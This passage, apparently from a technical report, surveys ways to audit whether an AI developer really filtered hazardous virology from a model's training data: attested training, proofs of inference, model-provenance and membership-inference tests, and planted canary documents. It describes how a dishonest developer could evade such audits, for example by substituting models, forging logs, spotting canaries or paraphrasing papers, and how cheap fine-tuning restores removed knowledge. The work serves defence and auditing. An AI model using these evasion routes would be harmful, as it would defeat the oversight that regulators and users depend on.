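A training enclave signs a hash of the final weights, and Liu and Sharma's chain of step records can include a hash of any checkpoint that the developer wants to release. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can hash it, and if the result matches the hash from the run, the downloaded weights are the ones the run produced. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of a model with 405 billion weights takes about seven minutes.

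Developers can also sign a released file with a private key, which protects users from tampered copies on download sites. The signature shows only who vouches for the file, so the verifier still has to match the file to the training record.

Exact hashes also fail after harmless changes. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the bytes and therefore the hash. Hashing the weight values themselves, layer by layer in a fixed order, solves that problem. It doesn't help with quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, or with merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Both change the values, so the new hash has no visible relation to the old one.

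Liu and Sharma's fingerprint starts by multiplying the weights by a fixed random matrix. A small change in the weights changes the product only slightly, so the fingerprint might seem more tolerant of such changes. For example, if a row of weights is (3.02, 0.97, 2.01) and the random matrix has the single column (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), the product is 3.3976. Quantization rounds the row to (3, 1, 2), and the product becomes 3.40, a difference of 0.07%.

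In their experiments, Liu and Sharma treat two products as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 100,000, which allows for rounding differences between machines. The difference for the quantized row is about 70 times that limit. Converting weights from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 can change each one by up to 0.4%, so a converted model would normally fail too. With a much looser limit, quantized models would pass, but so might a model with a little extra training, since that changes the weights only slightly.

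The verification procedure is stricter still. The verifier hashes the products and searches the chain for an exact match. It also recomputes an exact hash of the whole checkpoint and compares a random sample of individual weights. Any change to the weights after the last record will break the link to the attested run.

The developer can repair the link by recording the change. For quantization, it can publish the original weights and the conversion program, and if the program is deterministic, anyone can rerun it and compare hashes. If the developer wants to release only the quantized version, an enclave can convert the weights and sign the hashes of both versions. The hardware system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues attests quantization, among other operations. A merged model needs a record for each of its parents and one for the merge.

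### Records for the steps after pretraining

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. They continue with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset), reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts at tasks) and distillation (training on another model's output). Each of these steps changes the weights, and most could bring back what the filter removed.

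| Step | How removed content could return | What the record has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unfiltered examples in the new dataset | Starting weights, dataset, settings, final weights |
| Distillation | A teacher that has read the removed documents | The same, plus the teacher's weights and its output |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, or text that the model fetches with tools | Starting weights, prompts, generated text, tool output, scores, final weights |
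| Merging | One parent that trained on unfiltered data | All the parents, the merging program, the result |
| Quantization | Unlikely, because it adds no data | Weights before and after, the conversion program |

The starting weights in each record must match the final weights in the one before it. A model developed like Reflection's Beam would need at least five linked records: one each for pretraining, midtraining, the two specialised versions and their combination.

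Liu and Sharma's system leaves this link to the verifier, who receives a copy of the starting weights. The verifier can check whether they match the last checkpoint of an attested pretraining run, but nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model was trained on virology papers. A developer that keeps its weights secret will need an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to make this comparison.

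Fine-tuning is otherwise the easiest of these steps to attest. The datasets are usually far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so an auditor can run the declared filter on every example instead of a sample. Attested fine-tuning on GPUs already works for models with up to eight billion weights. Zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA fine-tuning also cover this step, though they provide little evidence about a pretraining filter.

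### Why reinforcement learning fits badly

Reinforcement learning doesn't suit schemes that need the data before the run, such as Choi and colleagues' seed-based scheme, because the model generates the data during training. A program or another model scores each answer, the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the adjusted model generates the next answers.

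Liu and Sharma can replay a recorded training step only if its result depends on nothing except the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The weight update in reinforcement learning could meet this condition if the batch includes the generated answers and their scores. Generating the answers usually doesn't meet it, because the model may run code, search the web or wait for another model's verdict, and a replay could get different results. The chain of step records would show that the weights followed from the recorded answers and scores, but not that the model wrote those answers or that the declared program scored them.

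Liu and Sharma handle evaluations in a similar way. Their system can record the inputs and outputs of a test that involves an outside environment, but their website doesn't check the scoring.

An auditor can check whether the model trained on anything the declared filter would have removed by running that filter on every recorded batch, including prompts and tool outputs. This may not require knowing who wrote the text. If the developer slipped virology papers into the batches and labelled them as the model's own answers, the filter should flag them just as it would in a web corpus. This approach depends on a complete record of the updates. It would also need a new test of the filter, since a classifier trained on web pages and papers may make more mistakes on a model's working notes.

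### Signed answers from a closed model

Many developers never release their weights, so users can't hash the model themselves. The developer can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment that signs a statement about each answer. Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, calls this statement an inference card. The card ties the answer to the question and to a particular model, which the developer can identify by a hash without revealing the weights. The verifier compares this hash with the last one in the training records.

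Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the idea to language models on protected GPUs, including whole chat sessions, where each answer also depends on the earlier messages. They report less than 11% overhead for common operations. The user gets the signed evidence with the answer and can pass it to a regulator, who can check it without having taken part in the conversation.

A signed answer is evidence only about that answer, so a developer could run the attested model for customers who ask for signatures and the virology-trained copy for everyone else. To prevent this, client software could reject unsigned answers, or auditors could pose as ordinary customers. Physical attacks on the hardware threaten attested answers just as they threaten attested training.

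### Proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs can link an answer to committed weights without special hardware, but they are too slow for a chat service. Liang and colleagues' proofs would take most of a minute per passage, even for models with just over a billion weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. A neural network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, layer by layer, while answering a question. The developer puts these numbers in a Merkle tree, commits to the root, and then opens only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. The security argument relies on a statistical property of neural networks, that models which behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate numbers.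 A developer that used another model would therefore have to invent numbers that fit both the attested model and the other model's answer.

This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger. Anchuri and colleagues tested an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They tried several ways of faking the intermediate numbers, including using gradient descent to reconstruct them, and none of the fakes evaded detection.

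One proof may miss a substituted model, but a service answers many questions. If each proof had a 10% chance of exposing the substitution, proofs for 44 answers would expose it with 99% probability. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits and for developers who would lose more from exposure than they could gain by cheating.

The method is least convincing against the cheapest substitution, a copy of the attested model with $49,000 of extra training. The method's security argument covers models that behave differently, but this copy would behave almost identically on ordinary questions, and its intermediate numbers might be close enough to pass. An auditor should therefore ask for proofs on questions about the removed subject, where the two models would differ most.

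Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version in which the user sends the question to two competing servers. If the answers differ, the servers can identify the correct one in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. If the model is secret, the developer would have to trust the second server's owner with the weights.

### Comparing answers

An auditor who has the attested weights could compare behaviour without using proofs. The auditor would run the model, send the same prompts to the public service, and check whether the next-token probabilities agree apart from rounding. This requires the service to report those probabilities.

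Looser comparisons can make separately trained models look related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) examined a published test that infers whether two models are related from how often they choose the same tokens. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, trained separately on two versions of the same dataset, agreed on about 80% of tokens, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77%. The test would have declared with great confidence that the two separately trained models were related. An unfiltered model and a filtered one from the same company would probably resemble each other in the same way, since they would share almost all their training data.

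### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test that checks a model for traces of the order of its training documents. Like Choi and colleagues' memorization test, it relies on the model's memory of those documents, which fades with further training but leaves a faint pattern.

The tester takes a random sample of short passages from the training data and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the tester subtracts the score from an unrelated reference model. It then ranks the passages by score and by position in the training order and computes the correlation *r* between the two rankings. If the model has nothing to do with the run and the developer shuffled its data, *r* should be close to zero. For *n* passages, the tester calculates

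*t* = *r* √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a value this large. This probability is the p-value. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With *r* = 0.01, 10,000 passages give *t* = 1, which chance would produce about one time in six. A million passages give *t* = 10, which chance would produce less than once in 10²³ attempts.

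Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error in a widely used model. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its memory matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An attestation scheme should catch honest mistakes like this one, which went unnoticed even though the project had published all its data.

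The tester needs only query access. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that the test would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. If the interface returns text without probabilities, the tester can ask the model to continue each passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. With one attempt on each of three million passages, this still gave a p-value of 0.00016 for a model with seven billion weights.

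The developer has to supply the training order, which is a trade secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. That would suit a filter audit, because the developer could reveal the order of harmless documents and keep the rest private.

The test is meant for a developer who suspects someone else of using its model and has no reason to falsify its own records. In a filter audit, the developer controls both the declared training order and the served model. It could score the documents after training and list them in whatever order produces a correlation. A Merkle tree that fixes each document's position before the run prevents this. The developer could also briefly train an unrelated model on documents from the end of the declared order, which might be enough to create such a small correlation. Or it could recognise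 the test passages, which come from its own corpus, and send only those to the attested model.

Even an honest result cannot rule out further training after the attested run. The test still detected the original training order after a model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, more text than the hypothetical developer's entire corpus. This persistence helps in tracking a stolen model, but in a filter audit it means the virology-trained copy would pass easily, because it does descend from the attested run.

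### Comparing the weights of two models

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are related by comparing their weights. The numbering of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one model has no special connection to unit 1 in a model that started from different random weights. Fine-tuning, however, keeps every unit in its place. The test finds the pairing of units that makes the two models' weights most similar. In related models, most units pair with the unit of the same number, while in unrelated models the pairing looks random. The test converts this difference into an exact p-value.

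Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent, and the p-value was still too small for the computer to represent. The test also correctly classified as unrelated two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random initializations.

An auditor could use this test to confirm that a released model descends from an attested checkpoint when fine-tuning has changed the weights and the hash no longer matches. The auditor could also check whether a supposedly new model started from the developer's older, unfiltered one. In that case the developer would want to hide the relationship, and could do so by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's output.

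Zhu and colleagues have a second version that resists this trick. It pairs the units twice, using two different measurements of their activity, and compares the pairings. Renumbering changes both in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs of models. The test detected the relationship in all 32 trials in which the researchers replaced one layer's main block of weights with a newly trained one. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

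Both versions need the weights of both models, so a developer with a closed model would have to give an auditor access or run the comparison in an enclave. They also don't detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's output. A developer could therefore transfer knowledge from its unfiltered model to a new one by distillation, and the two would still count as independent.

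## Testing from outside whether excluded documents were used

Hashes, replays, proofs and signed hardware reports all depend on records that the developer makes during the run. An auditor who lacks or doubts these records can still examine the finished model for traces of documents that the filter should have removed. This method, called membership inference, estimates from a model alone whether a given document was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a threat to privacy and showed that an outsider who could only query a commercial classifier could sometimes tell which records it was trained on. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where knowing that someone's record is in the data already reveals something about that person.

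### A score and a threshold

Membership inference tests the null hypothesis that the model never trained on a given document. The auditor looks for a score that would be unlikely if that were true. The simplest score is the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on, as in Choi and colleagues' memorization test.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 virology papers that the developer cannot have used. The auditor measures the model's loss on each paper and finds that the tenth lowest is 2.95. The auditor then flags any other paper with a loss below 2.95. About 1% of unused papers will fall below that threshold by chance, so the test's false positive rate is about 1%. The true positive rate is the share of used papers that the test flags.

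Testers often take the difference between the audited model's loss on a document and a reference model's loss, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did and as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes. If a reference model that never trained on the document has a loss of 3.02 and the audited model has a loss of 2.95, the difference of 0.07 is the evidence that the audited model trained on it.

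Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used document gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But a test with a respectable AUC can still be useless. Suppose a filter missed 245 of the 24,453 specialist papers, and a test flags 50% of used documents and 10% of unused ones. It would flag about 122 of the missed papers and 2,421 of the removed ones. A test that flags only 10% of used documents, but has a false positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 24 of each. An accusation against a developer therefore needs a very low false positive rate, even if the test then misses most of the used documents.

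### Results on large language models

Early results looked better than they were because the used and unused documents covered different topics. One popular benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used and articles from after 2022 as unused. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple classifier that only counted words, without access to any model, identified 94.7% of the "used" articles at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack.

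Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking a checkpoint from the middle of a training run and comparing documents used before it with documents used after it. Since the developer had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them yet. None of six published attacks told the groups apart significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

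Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that membership inference attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests, but those attacks avoided the expense of training reference models for the purpose. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether the attacks were too weak or the task too hard. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text. About half the models were trained on any given document, so the researchers could compare the target model's loss on it with typical losses from models that were and were not trained on it.

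This attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Training a 44-million-weight model with two passes through half the data, instead of one pass through all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

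Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights and whose developer published all the training data. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and much of that came from school mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. For some sources, the researchers compared used documents that had barely passed a quality filter with unused documents that it had barely rejected, which is close to the comparison a filter audit would make. On web pages chosen this way, the more effective attacks averaged 0.62. On academic papers, the source most likely to contain hazardous biology, they averaged 0.50.

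*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement. The Allen Institute for AI trained the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 on four trillion tokens and then on a final stage of 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and included one from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original model was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data apart from the replaced text.

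In 85% of the 4,832 pairs in which the model saw a new document exactly once, the loss fell more on the inserted document than on its partner. Yet the test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised it to 31.4%, largely because of short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites. With both changes, the test still caught only 12.5% of inserted arXiv papers.

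| Study | Model weights | Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | None | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 trained for the purpose | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 billion to 32 billion | Mostly none | 0.68 for the best attacks |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Nearly identical twin | 0.77 |

The method would probably perform worse in a real audit than it did in the last row. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents during roughly the last 1% of training, while a paper that got past a pretraining filter could appear anywhere in the preceding four trillion tokens. An outside auditor would also not have a twin of the audited model.

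### Pooling many documents

An auditor of a filter usually needs to know whether the training run used a whole collection that the filter should have removed, rather than a single document. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, proposes testing this through a trusted third party who can see the model's token probabilities. The third party scores the suspect documents and a similar set known to be unused, then tests whether the two sets' scores differ.

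Pooling pairs works because the noise averages out. In Banaei and colleagues' pairs, one exposure lowered the loss by 0.022 on average, but the difference between partners had a standard deviation of 0.031, so the noise in a single pair is larger than the signal. Across *n* pairs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.031 / √*n*. With 13 pairs it is 0.0086, and the signal is about 2.6 times as large. A test with a false positive rate of 5% then detects the collection 80% of the time. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different random order, and 87 with the published checkpoint from before the final stage, which an outsider could download.

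These figures assume that the model saw every suspect document. If it saw only a share *s* of them, the average signal is multiplied by *s*, and the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1 / *s*² if the noise stays the same. A filter that missed 10% of the papers would take about 1,200 pairs to detect, and one that missed 1% would take about 120,000, far more than the 24,453 specialist papers. With a pair for every paper, the smallest detectable share would be about 2%. Pooling could therefore expose a filter that never ran or one that failed badly, but not one that let a few hundred papers through. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a method for models that return only text, which fails when the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect documents.

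Testing more documents does not help if the comparison set is poorly matched. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on arXiv papers lowered the model's loss on other arXiv papers it had not trained on by 0.042, more than the 0.023 drop that came from training on the paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers with posts from question-and-answer sites, none of which were in the training data, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

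A filter audit is very prone to this error. A properly filtered corpus still contains harmless immunology and medicine, and training on that material could lower the model's loss on virology papers it never read. The auditor would need a comparison set of virology papers that the developer certainly did not use. Newly published papers qualify, but they have the same problem as the newer Wikipedia articles.

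### Why a high score does not prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better attacks cannot solve this problem. The false positive rate that matters is the probability that the same developer, training without the document, would have produced a model with an equally suspicious score. Measuring this rate would require the auditor to retrain the model many times without the document. Training 128 reference models, the number in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, would cost $12.8 billion for the hypothetical developer's $100 million model. An outside auditor would also not know the rest of the training data.

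Auditors therefore use substitutes that are easier to obtain, and Zhang and colleagues object to each one. Documents published after training differ in subject and style from earlier ones. Documents from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date are more alike, but the stated date may be wrong, and the developer may have collected the relevant websites long before the cutoff. Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, but publishing a text also affects other pages on the web.

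Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because fan sites, reviews and Wikipedia mention that name. In the same way, a model may predict a removed virology paper well because reviews and news articles that rightly passed the filter quoted its findings.

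A developer accused on this kind of evidence could readily dispute it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones. They describe a scenario in which an accused company demonstrates this to a judge and discredits the auditor. The developer could also present a forged training log that omits the document. Kong and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on images.

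The strength of Zhang and colleagues' objection depends on what the auditor can control. Banaei and colleagues could say how often their test was wrong because they had chosen by coin toss which documents went into the run. An auditor can do the same with documents written for the audit, but not with papers already on the web.

### Planting random documents

Suppose an auditor writes a list of 1,000 random strings, draws one at random, and publishes only that one. After training, the auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the published string, its losses cannot depend on which string the auditor drew, so the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. In general, if the auditor draws one item from *N*, the chance that an unused item ranks among the *k* lowest is at most

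*k* / *N*.

This bound needs no retraining, reference model or comparison set. It holds even if the model behaves oddly on some strings, because the auditor was no more likely to draw those than any others. It does require that the draw be random and that publishing the string not lead other people to write about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where only a crawler is likely to read it. Privacy researchers call such planted items canaries.

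Zhang and colleagues also accept a statistical watermark or long verbatim extracts as proof of use, but these would rarely help in a filter audit. In the watermarking research they cite, the mark was detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carried it, but even that is far more text than an auditor could plant. Extraction is also impractical for most documents. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack scored as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

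An auditor would test a filter by planting documents that the declared filter must remove, then checking whether the model learned them. No published study appears to have tried this on a pretraining filter. The closest is *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which tests whether a company trains on private documents that its users upload. The auditor opens accounts, uploads realistic documents that each contain a marker, and asks questions that make the model consult them. If the company keeps its promise not to train on the documents, it still trains on the questions, answers and user feedback, but the finished model should show no trace of the markers.

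A filter audit on these lines could run as follows:

1. The auditor writes 200 texts that use the filter's target vocabulary but contain nothing dangerous, and runs the declared filter on them to confirm that it removes every one.
2. For each text, the auditor writes 100 versions that differ in one distinctive passage, draws one version at random, and lodges a hash of the draws with an outside party.
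3. The chosen versions go into the raw corpus. The auditor either publishes them on sites that the developer crawls or slips them into data that it supplies.
4. After training, the auditor ranks the model's loss on each chosen version against the 99 that stayed private.

If the filter worked, each chosen version has a 1% chance of coming first, so about two of the 200 will do so by luck. Eight or more would come first in only about one audit in 1,000. If the filter never ran, and the planted texts were as easy to detect as a typical arXiv paper that Banaei and colleagues inserted once, about 12 of the 200 (6%) would come first, and at least eight would do so about nine times in ten.

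The 6% is optimistic, because Banaei and colleagues had a near-perfect reference model and planted their documents late in training. An auditor could make detection easier by planting several copies of each document. In their experiment, the test detected 14% of papers that appeared twice in training, 41% of those that appeared four times, and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although the last figures come from only about 100 pairs each. Developers usually remove duplicates, so each copy would need different text around the distinctive passage.

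The planted texts also have to look like ordinary writing, because a quality filter may remove random strings whether or not the hazard filter works. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) solves a similar problem by using a language model to write unique examples that resemble the real training data. It also recommends planting them in the run that produces the final model rather than in a separate test run.

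A dishonest developer that recognised the planted texts could delete them and train on everything else unfiltered. The auditor therefore has to keep them secret until after training, and a developer that supplies its own raw corpus should not handle them separately from that corpus. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not report.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

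Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a particular document, and runs the test that flagged 3.8% of used documents and 1% of unused ones. If the test flags the document, the probability that the model trained on it rises to 79%. If the test does not flag it, the probability falls only to 49%, because the test misses 96% of used documents.

A hit on a planted document can be far stronger evidence than a hit on a real one, because the model may have read a near-copy of the real document or a harmless page that quoted it. Eight first places out of 200 would refute the claim that the filter kept the planted texts out of the model. The result would not show how they got in, since the filter might have skipped some files or the developer might have added unfiltered data later.

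Failing to detect a planted text is stronger evidence that it was filtered out if the test would probably have detected it otherwise. To measure how likely detection is, the auditor could also plant 200 harmless texts of the same length that the filter should let through. If the test detects the harmless texts but not the ones the filter should have removed, the most natural explanation is that the filter removed them. If it detects neither, the audit doesn't show whether the filter worked.

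The traces also fade as the model trains on other text. Banaei and colleagues followed their inserted documents through 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Further training to follow instructions and solve problems left 89% of the inserted documents' average effect. *Hubble* (2025) found, in models with one and eight billion weights, that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and that models can forget text they stop seeing. It advises developers to place sensitive data early in training to protect privacy. A developer could also use early placement to hide hazardous documents from an auditor.

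Even a successful test on planted texts shows only how the filter treated similar documents, so a test with 200 English texts would not show how it treated papers in Chinese.

Rewriting a document also weakens its trace. For some papers, Banaei and colleagues trained the model on text from the papers' source files and then tested it on text extracted from the PDF. The effect was about a third as large, although the estimate is rough. At that strength, a pooled test would need about 100 pairs instead of 13. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve a text's sensitive information without matching its wording. A developer could therefore have a language model rewrite the virology papers before training, and the finished model might learn their content with little sign that it was trained on them. To detect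 that, the auditor would have to test what the model knows about the subject.

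## Whether the attested filter works

Testing what a model knows is also the main way to check claim 5, that the filter removes what it is meant to remove. Claim 5 can be false even if the proofs of claims 1 to 4 are all sound.

### A sound proof of a useless filter

Suppose the hypothetical developer declares a filter that uses the rule from O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, which flags any document containing at least two listed terms. The developer's list has only two terms, so the filter removes only documents that contain both. Each term appears in 4,000 of the 400 million documents, and the filter removes the 40 that contain both.

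Every method described so far would confirm the developer's account. An enclave could correctly attest that the filter processed all 400 million documents. An auditor could sample any number of documents from the committed corpus without finding one that the filter would flag, because the filter has already removed them. Replays and proofs would show that the training run used only this corpus. Yet even if all 40 removed documents were among the 24,453 specialist papers, the filter's recall would be 0.16%, and the model would train on the other 24,413.

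An auditor reading the declared filter would immediately notice if it listed only two terms. It would be much harder to notice that a list of 3,000 plausible terms omitted the few hundred most important ones, and nobody can judge a classifier by reading its weights.

### What a serious filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% in tests. At that rate it would miss about 490 of the 24,453 papers. The researchers measured recall mainly on 9,782 documents, which were papers on the target subjects or versions that a language model had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams or articles. They also tested the blocklist on 1,027 hazardous web documents, but they had chosen these from documents it had already flagged, so it could not miss any. Adding them raised the recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly as a perfect score on them would. The test therefore shows little about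 how much hazardous material the blocklist misses on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained almost entirely on papers may struggle with other kinds of text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much classifier errors weaken a filter. They removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data of small language models. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed far more text could make up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at other subjects.

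Harmless documents can also contain short hazardous passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about hydroponic farming with a sentence on bacteria in salad vegetables. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. To predict medical text as well as a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation if the filter removed documents, and less than 1/7,000 if it removed tokens.

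Attesting a token filter would take different records. In one version, the filter replaces the flagged tokens with a blank marker, so the committed corpus no longer contains them. In another, the flagged tokens stay in the corpus, but the training program ignores them when it computes the gradient. An auditor who searched that corpus would find the hazardous text and need proof that the training program had ignored it.

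*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keyword rules cannot separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. It proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them. A developer that did this could not claim that its model was never trained on the material.

A plain string search also depends on spelling and language. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells, but a search for it misses the British spelling "haematopoiesis" and the Chinese word. Other terms, such as "aav2/8", a virus used to carry genes into cells, look the same in most languages, so some translated papers would still trigger the filter. Text in a simple code, such as one that shifts every letter by one place, would probably not trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues trained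 on an English web corpus, so their results do not show how much translation matters.

Text written by an unfiltered model could also bring back some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the specialist papers with false content to teach filtered models the wrong facts, but training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarised the models with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess answers. Accurate synthetic text would presumably teach more. A developer that adds synthetic data therefore has to filter it too, and the filter has to recognise hazardous content in text that reads differently from a paper.

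### What filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the same architecture and different filters, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about dual-use biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the researchers made two cleaner versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, called a cloze test, they compare the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

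| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

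Every filter brought the cloze score down to about the level of guessing. With 1,076 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points, so this test cannot be used to rank the four filters. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which may reflect both remaining knowledge and skill at choosing between options. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

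The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the specialist papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give a less favorable assessment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time, and they treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance. In either case, the attacker needs the specialist papers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble.

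Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user or a search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the specialist papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the matching abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that a person with a search tool could read the abstract without the model's help. That argument is weaker if the model can explain or combine documents the person would not understand.

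### How little text restores the knowledge

Rathi and Radford's results support the main finding in another subject, medicine. Their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and filtering was more effective in larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that the effect of filtering grew with model size in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights made them worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects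 of viral mutations. The unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

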